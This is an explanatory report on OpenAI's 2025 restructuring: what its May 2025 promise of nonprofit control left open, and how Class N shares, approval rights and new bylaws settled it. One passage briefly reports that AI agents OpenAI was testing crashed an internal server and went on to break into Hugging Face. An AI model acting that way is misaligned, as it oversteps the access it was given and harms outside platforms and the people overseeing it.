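# OpenAI's May 2025 promise of nonprofit control: what it committed to, what it left open, and how that was settled

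## OpenAI's structure before May 2025

OpenAI, the San Francisco organisation that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. Since 2019 the charity has controlled a business that builds and sells AI systems and raises money from investors. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. On 5 May 2025 it announced instead that the charity would keep control, that the business would become a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), and that the charity would be a large shareholder in it. The announcement left most of the terms open. OpenAI settled many of them in negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the two states' chief law officers, and completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

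OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI built such a system, whoever controlled the organisation would have a large say in deciding when it was safe to release and who shared the proceeds.

### The charity and its legal purpose

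The charity is a Delaware corporation legally named OpenAI, Inc. Most people call it "the nonprofit", and since October 2025 it has been named the OpenAI Foundation. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk launched it in December 2015, according to OpenAI's (2025) answer to a lawsuit Musk later brought. Musk left the board in February 2018.

The certificate of incorporation that created OpenAI's nonprofit is dated 8 December 2015, and a copy accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general. Article Third of the certificate limits the corporation to charitable and educational purposes under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, which exempts charities from income tax. Its specific purpose is to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", and the resulting technology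 is to benefit the public. The article also states that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person."

Article Fifth irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's property to the purposes in Article Third and bars any of its income or assets from going to the benefit of a director, an officer or any other private person. If the nonprofit dissolves, whatever remains after its debts must go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government for a public purpose. Under Article Sixth, the corporation has no capital stock, so nobody owns it. Only the sitting directors could elect or remove directors, because the bylaws in the same filing made them the only members and gave that power to members alone.

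AGI does not appear in the 2015 text. OpenAI later amended it, and by April 2020 the purpose was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The amended text still barred private gain. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which legal scholars, nonprofit organisations and former OpenAI employees opposed the restructuring, takes its title from that bar and bases much of its argument on the amended purpose.

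The founders do not seem to have planned a business at first. When OpenAI applied for tax exemption in September 2016, it indicated that it did not intend to enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations or help develop commercial products, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

### The LLC and its manager

According to OpenAI (2024), donors gave the nonprofit about $137 million in cash over its early years, and in 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion. Most of that would go on computing power and salaries for scarce researchers. A charity cannot sell shares, so to raise the money OpenAI created a business that could take investment and placed it under the nonprofit.

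OpenAI (2019) announced the new company that March and called it a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit and anything above the limit would belong to the nonprofit. The company raised just over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft. It began as a limited partnership, OpenAI, L.P., and became a limited liability company in January 2023. OpenAI has since used "the LLC" to refer to the business over the whole period from 2019, and the change of legal form makes little difference to the questions that arose in 2025.

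The members of a limited liability company can decide who manages it, what the manager may do and, within limits, whose interests the manager must serve. They set these terms in a private contract called an operating agreement. OpenAI used that freedom in two ways.

Before May 2025, the nonprofit controlled and governed OpenAI's business through a company it wholly owned, OpenAI GP LLC. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, a holding company further down the chain pooled the interests of the nonprofit, the employees and the investors. It owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company in which Microsoft had a minority economic interest. Investors at each level had bought a claim on profits, but the nonprofit kept the right to manage the business.

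The nonprofit's directors could therefore act on the business themselves, without persuading a second board. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who worked on Not For Private Gain's letters, said in a May 2025 interview that the nonprofit could, for example, directly stop the LLC from releasing a model that looked unsafe (Wiblin, 2025, *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*). In practice the nonprofit did little besides control the business. It had 11 employees in 2020, and its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (OpenAI, 2020) listed the language model GPT-3 among its accomplishments for the year, achieved "through its control of OpenAI, L.P." The nonprofit's board used its power most visibly in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive. Almost the entire staff backed him, and he was reinstated before the end of the month.

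The operating agreement also ranked the mission above profit. Its central clause was a notice to investors and employees that the company's duties to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". (The Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does.) Investors agreed in writing to this order of priority and to a warning that the company might never make a profit and was not obliged to make one. The same notice appears at the top of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for an affiliate in which OpenAI staff held interests.

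Altman described OpenAI's structure to Congress in May 2023 as a set of safeguards. The nonprofit fully controlled the business, and its directors, most of whom were independent and held no equity, had to further the mission. Binding commitments capped profits. AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern and was excluded from Microsoft's licence.

OpenAI had not published the main operating agreement by the time of its May 2025 announcement, as Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2025) noted. The public knew it from excerpts in the 2019 announcement, a summary on OpenAI's website and related filings. Those sources agree on the two main points, that the nonprofit was the manager and that the mission took priority. They do not provide a list of the nonprofit's powers, so the public could not look up exactly what the nonprofit stood to lose in 2025.

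### Charities, public benefit corporations and their supervisors

Corporate directors have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with loyalty and care for those the organisation serves. A charity's directors owe these duties to its charitable purpose and to the people it is meant to benefit. A charity may earn money and own a profitable business, but its directors must treat profit only as a means to that purpose. OpenAI's directors were unusual only in the breadth of their purpose, which was to benefit all of humanity.

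A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company. Its shareholders normally elect its board and can receive dividends, and it can sell ordinary stock to investors. Unlike a conventional corporation, it must name a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, and its directors must take that benefit into account. Delaware has had a statute for such companies for more than a decade. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, and the clothing company Patagonia are both PBCs.

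The directors' duty is a duty to balance. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers listed the three interests that section 362(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts on the scales:

- the public benefit that the company has named, which in OpenAI's case would be its mission
- the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects
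- the financial interests of the shareholders

If a product would earn a great deal but set back the organisation's public purpose, a charity's directors have to decide by the purpose, while a PBC's directors have to weigh the purpose against the return to shareholders. This is true even if the PBC has copied its public benefit word for word from a charity's certificate. How far a PBC may alter that default became a central legal question of 2025. One practical advantage of a PBC over an LLC is that its certificate of incorporation is public, while an LLC's operating agreement usually is not.

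Charities and companies also answer to different people. Shareholders who think a company's directors are failing them can vote the directors out, sue them or sell their shares. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too many and too scattered to go to court, so state law makes the attorney general responsible for protecting its purpose and property on the public's behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls Delaware's attorney general the "representative of beneficiaries". No official has the same role at an ordinary company or a PBC. The state can prosecute a company that breaks the law, but it leaves shareholders to judge whether the directors are running the business for the right ends.

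While the LLC existed, the nonprofit's board managed the business. The attorneys general had authority over that board, so their supervision extended indirectly to the business.

Two states were involved because OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and operated in California. Delaware's claim rested on its law, which governs the nonprofit and its directors' duties. California's rested on the San Francisco headquarters and the charitable assets there. California requires most charities that hold assets or do business in the state to register with its attorney general within thirty days of first receiving assets. OpenAI registered late. It gave 7 January 2016 as the date it first received assets, and the registry stamped the form on 28 August 2017.

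California courts have also treated the assets of a charity operating in the state as property in a charitable trust, and the attorney general must ensure that such property is put to its proper use. A coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders relied on those cases when it asked California to intervene in April 2025, in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI’s Violations of Charitable Trust*. OpenAI denied any misuse of charitable assets, which it said consisted mainly of the nonprofit's stakes in the business. Restructuring the business meant exchanging this charitable property for something else, so the two offices had to check that the exchange was fair. OpenAI declined to argue about which state's law should govern, or how far California's authority extended, while its talks with both offices were going on.

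### The December 2024 plan

By autumn 2024 OpenAI was preparing to change its structure again. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review of the plan on 9 October, after news of it had come out and more than two months before OpenAI confirmed it.

OpenAI confirmed the plan in a post of 27 December 2024. It proposed to turn the LLC into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares and with OpenAI's mission as its public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the LLC for shares, at a value determined by independent financial advisers, and would hire its own staff to pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI expected this to make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history, but the nonprofit would no longer have a controlling role, as Fortune (2024)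 reported the same day. OpenAI's main reason for the change was that it needed far more capital than it had once imagined, and investors at that scale wanted conventional equity. It also objected that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission. In May 2025, OpenAI kept the PBC and the ordinary shares but dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control.

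## What the May 2025 statement promised and left unsaid

OpenAI (2025) published the May statement on its website as a post called *Evolving OpenAI's structure*. It opens with a note by Bret Taylor, chair of the nonprofit's board, which has four bulleted points and a paragraph on how the board reached its decision. A much longer letter from Altman to employees follows, and most of it is not about structure. Altman wrote first about putting AI tools in everyone's hands, which he said required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions, and then about how OpenAI would reorganise.

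Both men wrote that OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. Taylor called those talks "constructive dialogue". Jennings later claimed more of the credit. When her office announced her decision in October, it wrote in Delaware News' *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) that the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. Both offices were still reviewing the plan in May, so OpenAI was making its promise to two officials who could still oppose the restructuring.

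### Promises, aims and deferred matters

Taylor stated his four points as things that would happen, and Altman repeated them. Altman introduced OpenAI's goals with the words "we want". On several other matters, they gave only a process or a list of people still to consult. The table sorts the main passages this way.

| Subject | What Taylor or Altman wrote | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit oversees and controls the business and will continue to; "That will not change" | Commitment |
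| Legal form | The LLC will become a PBC | Commitment |
| Mission | The PBC will have the same mission as the nonprofit | Commitment |
| Shareholding | The nonprofit will be a "large" (Taylor) or "big" (Altman) shareholder | Commitment, without a figure |
| Investors' returns | OpenAI is moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" | Commitment, without terms |
| Charitable work | The nonprofit should be the "largest and most effective nonprofit in history" | Aim |
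| Access | OpenAI should raise enough to make its services broadly available | Aim |
| Safety | OpenAI wants to "deliver beneficial AGI" | Aim |
| Size of the stake | "an amount supported by independent financial advisors" | Deferred |
| Charitable programmes | A commission of outside advisers will make recommendations | Deferred |
| Remaining details | OpenAI will work them out with the attorneys general, Microsoft and the commission | Deferred |

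Nonprofit control was the statement's only new commitment. The rest, including the reliance on independent financial advisers, came from the December 2024 plan. How much OpenAI had changed course therefore depended on what it meant by control.

The plans for the nonprofit's charitable work had hardly changed either. Altman's letter added only public services to the fields OpenAI had named in December. He did not say how the nonprofit would use its control of the business, or whether it would have its own staff to help.

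### Gaps in the wording

OpenAI did not define "control". Under the LLC, it had meant that the nonprofit managed the company. A corporation's controlling shareholder normally has the weaker power to elect the directors, who then run the company. Taylor and Altman used the same verb for both the existing and future arrangements, so readers could not tell which kind of power the nonprofit would have.

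Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI’s retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, immediately asked whether the nonprofit would have any meaningful say over the PBC's daily activities. He also asked whether it would hold supervoting shares, which carry extra votes, or whether new investors could dilute its control along with its stake. OpenAI might need trillions of dollars, so it would presumably sell a lot of new stock.

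Reports conflicted even on whether the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors. *Wired* reported that it could, according to Bye's article in the newsletter Transformer, *Who will ‘control’ OpenAI?* Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had not decided. OpenAI's lawyers cleared this up on 15 May in their reply to the San Francisco Foundation's petition, telling Bonta that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for significant decisions, including a change to the mission or a sale of the company. These powers fall short of managing the business. The lawyers added that other "details remain to be determined".

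OpenAI was just as vague about the nonprofit's shareholding. In a post on X on the day of the announcement, it called the nonprofit a "significant owner", according to Neowin's *OpenAI will not transition into a for-profit company*. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, observed that OpenAI had taken care not to call the nonprofit the largest or the majority shareholder. She thought OpenAI would have said so up front if it expected either, as she explained in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, a podcast interview recorded on 6 May.

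OpenAI still had to establish a fair market value for the nonprofit's stake and was asking the attorneys general for input, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives, *Microsoft Is Key Holdout for OpenAI Restructuring Plan* (2025). Without a figure, outsiders could not compare what the nonprofit would receive with what it was giving up. In September, Taylor's *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) put the stake at more than $100 billion.

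Much of what the nonprofit was giving up lay in the profit caps, which Altman addressed in one sentence. He wrote that the "complex capped-profit structure" had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but did not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He never explicitly said that the caps would go, though ordinary stock puts no ceiling on an investor's return. He also did not say what the nonprofit would get for its right to all profits above the caps. He called the exchange "not a sale" and presented the new shares as a source of money for charitable programmes. He did not make clear whether the financial advisers were to put a price on the lost right.

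The journalist Garrison Lovely found Altman's reasoning weak. In Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, he argued that if competition had made enormous profits unlikely, the profit caps would rarely matter and investors would have little reason to fight them. Yet investors had reportedly pushed to remove them.

Altman wrote about AGI throughout his letter but did not say who would own it, although OpenAI had until then reserved it for the nonprofit. He also did not mention the OpenAI Charter. The statement omitted how many directors on either board would be independent.

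The May 2025 statement also gave no rule for cases where safety and profit conflict. Altman wrote that "our commitment to safety grows stronger" as AI accelerates, but he did not say whether safety would come before profit. Taylor came closest to a ranking when he described a PBC as a company that "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission", though he did not say which comes first. The LLC's operating agreement had put the mission first.

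The statement also had no legal force of its own. It was a public announcement and did not amend a certificate of incorporation or form part of an agreement with either state. Taylor introduced it as "an updated plan". The previous plan was little more than four months old, and the board could have changed this one too. To make the promises enforceable, OpenAI would have to write them into the PBC's founding documents or into terms agreed with the attorneys general.

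### The press call

Taylor and Altman spoke to reporters on a call the same day. *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, by O'Brien and Beaty (2025) for the Associated Press, reported that Taylor declined to say how large the nonprofit's stake would be. He said that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors and that at first they would probably be the people already on the nonprofit's board. Obsolete noted that he presented this as a "technical detail", but it was more specific than anything in the post about how control would work. If so, the same people would initially both supervise the company and run it.

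Altman was clearer about the caps on investors' earnings than he had been in his letter. He said OpenAI would go ahead with its earlier plan to remove them, according to Reuters' report in BusinessWorld's *OpenAI dials back conversion plan, nonprofit to retain control*. A longer version of the Associated Press story, in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Reverses Course, Says Its Nonprofit Will Continue to Control Business* (2025), mentioned only a cap "for some investors", so the extent of the change was still a little unclear.

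Taylor also told reporters that the new structure would be "extremely close" to the existing one. That is fair about which organisation sits at the top, but harder to accept for the rest of the structure, since OpenAI was about to replace the LLC, its operating agreement and the caps.

Much of the call was about money. OpenAI had announced in March that it would raise up to $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, in a round led by the Japanese group SoftBank. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) explained that the round required OpenAI to restructure by the end of 2025, and that an earlier round had set a two-year deadline. Obsolete reported that investors could reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if OpenAI missed the deadlines. Ten days after the call, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had already declined to invest because of the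 existing structure.

Altman therefore had to persuade investors as well as regulators. He described the new plan as a compromise that worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". He said a "fully normal company" might raise money more easily, but OpenAI did not want to be one, and the plan was "well over the bar" of what it needed. He still expected money from SoftBank. He said he was "happy not to have" money from investors who liked the business but did not care about the mission.

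### First reactions

SoftBank accepted the plan the following week. NBC DFW reported that its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said "nothing has really changed" and that SoftBank had expected something similar. Microsoft took longer. Advisor Perspectives reported that it had invested $13.75 billion and was the biggest holdout among the investors because it wanted to be sure the new structure protected its investment. Microsoft reportedly had the right to block the restructuring.

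SoftBank's ready agreement may show that investors had mainly wanted ordinary shares without caps, and could accept a nonprofit in charge once they had them. *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a thread in which Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested that investors were instead satisfied because they expected the new plan to weaken the nonprofit enough. Wiblin thought OpenAI might be continuing with almost the same plan under a more attractive description, though he allowed that he could be wrong and that OpenAI itself might not yet know the details.

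Musk's side agreed with SoftBank that little had changed. Marc Toberoff, Musk's lead lawyer in his suit against OpenAI, said the announcement "changes nothing", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Says OpenAI Reform Proposal ‘Changes Nothing’* (2025). He said charitable assets would still go to private persons, including Altman, other investors and Microsoft. He also objected that the nonprofit would go from holding a majority of the equity to a sharply reduced share. Musk continued the lawsuit, which an OpenAI spokesperson called baseless and a "bad-faith attempt to slow us down".

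Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, also saw little change, but he was comparing the plan with OpenAI's existing structure. He told Axios that OpenAI had in effect promised to keep the status quo, under which he believed the company had subordinated safety and rushed risky products to market since November 2023. Keeping the nonprofit in control would not help much if it did not use that control.

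The California charities that had petitioned Bonta in April renewed their call for an investigation. Fred Blackwell, chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation, said that OpenAI should transfer its charitable assets to "an independent public trust completely separate from any for-profit interests". OpenAI's proposal would instead tie the nonprofit more closely to the company, because the nonprofit's resources would rise and fall with the value of its shares in the PBC.

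Chan Loui, by contrast, wanted the nonprofit to stay inside the enterprise. She thought its ability to shape the development of AGI from within was a significant asset, and that the announcement was a big deal because OpenAI had promised to preserve that ability. She would even accept losing the caps if the nonprofit got enough in return, by which she meant control over the charitable purpose, including the power to slow down and put profit second. "The words are great," she said, "but what's going to back that up?" She did not know whether OpenAI had been vague on purpose or had not made up its mind. Either way, she argued, the attorneys general had their best chance to secure the terms before the restructuring went through.

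Mowshowitz, though more suspicious, reached a similar position. He found the plan acceptable in principle if the nonprofit's control worked in practice, its stake matched the value of its existing claim on profits, and it spent the money on its original mission. He worried that the nonprofit would instead buy OpenAI's services for other charities and become a marketing arm. But he also thought that, even without a vigilant board, nonprofit control would give OpenAI's managers cover against investors if they wanted to put safety ahead of profit.

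Former employees were divided too. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, called the decision "a win for the broader public", though he regretted that OpenAI had needed public pressure and the attorneys general to reach it. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI who led the Not For Private Gain campaign, was glad that OpenAI was listening but asked two questions it had not answered: whether its commercial goals would remain legally subordinate to its charitable mission, and who would own the technology it developed. Hedley said OpenAI had made the primacy of the mission very clear in 2019 but had not done so this time. Hedley later told a Politico podcast that, based on what was public, the announcement did "not seem at all like a victory".

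Neither attorney general committed to a position on the plan. Jennings said she would review whether it fit OpenAI's charitable purpose and whether the nonprofit kept "appropriate control over the for-profit entity". Bonta's office called its review "an ongoing matter".

### The Not For Private Gain letter of May 2025

Hedley and four others set out the legal case in a letter to Bonta and Jennings that month. The others were Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and Michael Dorff of UCLA's law school, who has written a book on public benefit corporations. Not For Private Gain (2025) presented the letter as a brief update to the group's open letter of 17 April.

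OpenAI had published so few details that the five wrote about what would happen by default. They applied Delaware's ordinary rules for PBCs and assumed no special terms that OpenAI had not publicly promised. Their conclusions are therefore conditional, and OpenAI could answer them by adopting better terms. They made three claims:

- **Directors' duties.** The PBC's directors would not have to put the charitable mission above all else unless the company's certificate of incorporation required it.
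- **Nonprofit control.** As a controlling shareholder, the nonprofit would lack the power to make them do so.
- **Enforcement.** If the nonprofit's board lost power over the business, the attorneys general would lose it too.

The group also reviewed six safeguards that it had listed in April and believed the existing structure provided. It found that, by default, OpenAI would lose the priority of purpose over profit, the leadership's enforceable duty to that purpose, and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI. The profit caps would certainly go. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it would keep a majority of independent directors or the Charter's promise to stop and assist. By the group's count, the May announcement had not clearly secured any of the six, although the group called it a possible "step in the right direction".

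The signatories asked the attorneys general for a clause in the PBC's certificate giving directors and officers a primary duty to the mission and the Charter, ahead of shareholders' interests, and for a means of enforcing that duty. For enforcement, OpenAI could give the nonprofit by contract at least the powers it had under the LLC agreement, including the power to fire the PBC's executives and directors, or set up other oversight as independent and robust as that of the attorneys general. The signatories also warned that giving up the profit caps and the ownership of AGI would transfer potentially extraordinary wealth and power from the public to OpenAI's investors, though they did not argue the case on either in the letter.

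## How the nonprofit controls the company

The signatories asked for contractual powers because directors run a corporation, and even very large shareholders do not. Not For Private Gain cited a 2005 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court, *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff*, on how little a shareholder can do directly. Shareholders can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and accept or reject fundamental transactions that the directors propose. The court quoted the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who wrote that holding most of the votes "does not in itself place a shareholder in a position of active control."

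### From managing the business to choosing its directors

Until October 2025, the nonprofit's board could give the business orders, and the LLC had to comply. Before the change, Whitmer told Wiblin that under an ordinary PBC the nonprofit would no longer control the company directly and would only choose who did. If the company was about to release a model that looked unsafe, the nonprofit would have to rely on the directors it had elected to stop the release.

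Whitmer thought the nonprofit's control could shrink much further. Its unusual powers came from the LLC's operating agreement, which would lapse along with the LLC. Unless OpenAI wrote equivalent powers into the new company's documents, the nonprofit would have only the default powers of a shareholder under Delaware law. In mid-May, Whitmer called the power to hire and fire directors the "absolute baseline" and said it would be shocking if OpenAI offered less, but Bloomberg had reported that even this was still undecided.

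Firing directors might not change much either. A shareholder can replace a board whose decision it dislikes, but the new directors take on the same legal duties as the old ones. Not For Private Gain pointed out that directors elected by the nonprofit might conclude that their duty required them to put profit first in a particular case. Their replacements might conclude the same, even if they expected to lose their seats for it. Suing the directors would be even slower. Whitmer worried that nobody can take back a dangerous model after its release, so the nonprofit needed a way to act beforehand.

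Whitmer said that a PBC is harder to customize than an LLC, but the letter also noted that Delaware law lets a certificate of incorporation regulate the powers of directors and stockholders. OpenAI could therefore give the nonprofit more power than it would have by default.

### Ways to give a shareholder control

Dorff, who signed the letter, had described the main options on the day of OpenAI's announcement, in Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*.

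The simplest way to give the nonprofit control would have been to give it a majority of the ordinary shares, with one vote per share. It would then have elected the board and been in charge, as Dorff put it, "at least for a while". If the company kept issuing shares to raise money and the nonprofit did not buy its portion, the nonprofit would eventually lose its majority. OpenAI could not have used this method, because the nonprofit held 26% of the equity after the recapitalization.

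Dorff thought two classes of stock would be more stable. In one version, only the nonprofit would hold super-voting shares. Suppose it owns 260 of a company's 1,000 shares, and each of its shares carries ten votes instead of one. It would have 2,600 of the 3,340 votes, or 78%. The company would have to issue another 1,860 ordinary shares, nearly tripling the total, before the nonprofit's votes fell to half. That is a large margin for most companies, though perhaps less so for OpenAI, whose chief executive has written of needing trillions of dollars. The nonprofit would also lose votes whenever it sold super-voting shares to pay for charitable work.

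Dorff thought it "even better" to define a class of stock with the right to elect a majority of the board. The number of shares in the class then doesn't matter, because the right belongs to the class itself. OpenAI chose this method and went further than Dorff's example by letting its special class appoint the whole board.

### The Class N shares

Delaware approved OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation on 28 October 2025, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Only the nonprofit holds the company's special class of stock, called Class N common stock.

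OpenAI had agreed the main terms with California the day before, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) ("the California memorandum"). Under paragraph 2, as long as the nonprofit holds Class N stock, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it also has the power to remove them. Delaware's condition, as reported by Delaware News (2025), has almost the same wording. In both texts, "sole" applies to appointing directors but not to removing them.

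The omission matters because other stockholders can remove directors too. Under Article V of the certificate, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites, a two-thirds vote of the stockholders can remove a director, but stockholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI Group started with seven directors, so the other stockholders could remove at most two in a year. They could not choose the replacements, because only the nonprofit appoints directors.

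OpenAI's *Our structure* page says that the nonprofit appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and "can replace directors at any time". This is accurate, but the page leaves out the other stockholders, who can also dismiss directors, so it could give the impression that only the nonprofit can.

The nonprofit can also remove a director more easily than the other stockholders can. Its board can do so by a vote at a board meeting, while the others have to organise a stockholder vote and win two-thirds of it. On Not For Private Gain's reading, the nonprofit's own ordinary shares count in that vote. At closing the nonprofit held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If the nonprofit opposed a removal, reaching two-thirds would therefore have required Microsoft's votes and nearly all of the remaining 47%.

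### Actions that need the nonprofit's approval

The power to choose directors would be worth little if those directors could then rewrite the rules. Paragraph 7 of the California memorandum therefore lists six things that OpenAI Group cannot do without the nonprofit's prior written approval, again for as long as the nonprofit holds Class N stock:

1. amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines
2. amend the article of its certificate that states its mission
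3. agree to or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event", or a sale of material assets of the company and its subsidiaries taken as a whole
4. issue more Class N shares
5. issue or create shares that can vote on the election of directors, or give that vote to existing shares, with an exception for some uses of Class B stock
6. change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately and adversely affects the rights of the Class N holder

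In company financing, a deemed liquidation event is usually a merger or sale that transfers control, which the contract treats as if the company had been wound up. OpenAI's lawyers had already told California in May that a sale or a change of mission would need the nonprofit's consent. Items 4 to 6 are new and protect the Class N shares. Without them, OpenAI Group could have sold Class N shares to investors, created another class of shares with its own board seats, or removed the nonprofit's rights by amendment.

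Some of the wording is loose. Item 6 covers changes that hurt the Class N holder disproportionately, so a change that hurt all stockholders equally might not need approval. Item 3 depends on what counts as material. Further detail is in what the memorandum calls "definitive documents".

The exception for Class B stock is harder to interpret. OpenAI Group can issue Class B shares to pay for an acquisition, and can authorise more of them, without asking the nonprofit. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, summarised this as permission to issue Class B shares so long as they do not vote. That is probably too simple, because the exception is to a rule about shares that vote on the election of directors, and it would be unnecessary if Class B shares clearly had no such vote. The shares cannot carry a power to appoint directors, which paragraph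 2 gives to the nonprofit alone. Any vote they do have may relate to the stockholders' power to remove directors, but the memorandum does not make this clear.

All six items are vetoes, so the nonprofit can block a change that OpenAI Group's board wants but cannot order one that the board does not want. The list also omits most of what the company does. OpenAI Group can set its budget, price its products, sign contracts with customers, borrow money and hire executives without the nonprofit's written approval. It can also sell ordinary shares that carry no vote on the election of directors, so the nonprofit cannot use paragraph 7 to veto the dilution of its own ordinary stake.

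### What happens when OpenAI issues new shares

Suppose the company with 1,000 ordinary shares in the earlier example now has one vote per share, and the nonprofit holds 260 shares and buys no more. If the company issues 250 new shares to investors, the nonprofit has 260 of 1,250 votes, or 20.8%. If the company issues 1,000 new shares instead, the nonprofit has 260 of 2,000 votes, or 13%. In general, the nonprofit's percentage of the votes is 26 ÷ (1 + new shares ÷ original shares).

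The table shows this shrinking vote alongside the nonprofit's Class N rights on a board of seven. The last column shows how much support investors would need among the other ordinary shares to remove a director the nonprofit wanted to keep, if every ordinary share has one vote.

| Ordinary shares in total | Nonprofit's share of the ordinary vote | Directors the nonprofit appoints | Support needed among other holders to remove a director |
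|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% | 7 of 7 | 90% |
| 1,250 | 20.8% | 7 of 7 | 84% |
| 2,000 | 13% | 7 of 7 | 77% |

The third column never changes because the nonprofit appoints directors through its Class N stock, and issuing more ordinary shares doesn't affect that right. Investors could affect it only if OpenAI Group took one of the steps in items 4 to 6, which the nonprofit could refuse. Under the memorandum's terms, the nonprofit could sell ordinary shares to fund its grants and still appoint the entire board.

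As dilution reduces its ordinary stake, the nonprofit can block fewer attempts by other stockholders to remove a director (last column).

The nonprofit's stake can fall quickly when OpenAI raises money. OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March that it had closed a $122 billion round at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that money bought new shares at that price, the new investors received about 14.3% of the company, and the nonprofit's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%. The nonprofit would then have a smaller share of the votes, but its stake would be worth about $190 billion, up from about $130 billion when the restructuring closed.

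An IPO would probably mean another large issue of shares. OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026 and had not decided on the timing, according to WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*.

### Where the control is weak

The nonprofit lost the power to manage the company, and the Class N shares do not restore it. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded on 4 November 2025, Whitmer said that the nonprofit had less control than before the restructuring but a lot more than it would have had under the December 2024 plan. Not For Private Gain agreed on both points and called the change a "significant downgrade" from management-level control. The nonprofit now has to work through the directors it has appointed, except on safety and security, where a committee of its board can intervene directly and even halt a release.

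This matters when events move fast. On 4 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing crashed one of its internal servers. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the company patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A nonprofit board is unlikely to replace a company's directors within three days, so its power to appoint them is of little use in a case like this. The board would have to learn of the problem in time and rely on the committee's special rights, which cover only safety and security. The same group asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which does not obviously fall under any of the six items in paragraph 7.

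#### Dismissing the chief executive

The nonprofit also lost its direct power to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman without telling its own chair, Greg Brockman, that it was meeting, Fortune (2023) reported. Under the new structure OpenAI Group's board makes that decision, and bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to vote for dismissal. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. An analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was an expert witness for Musk, revealed the change in May 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).

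The two-thirds threshold initially required no more votes than a simple majority, because OpenAI Group began with six non-employee directors and four votes would meet either threshold. With eight non-employee directors, dismissal would take six votes instead of five. OpenAI had added two directors to both boards by September 2026, which would bring the number to eight if nobody left.

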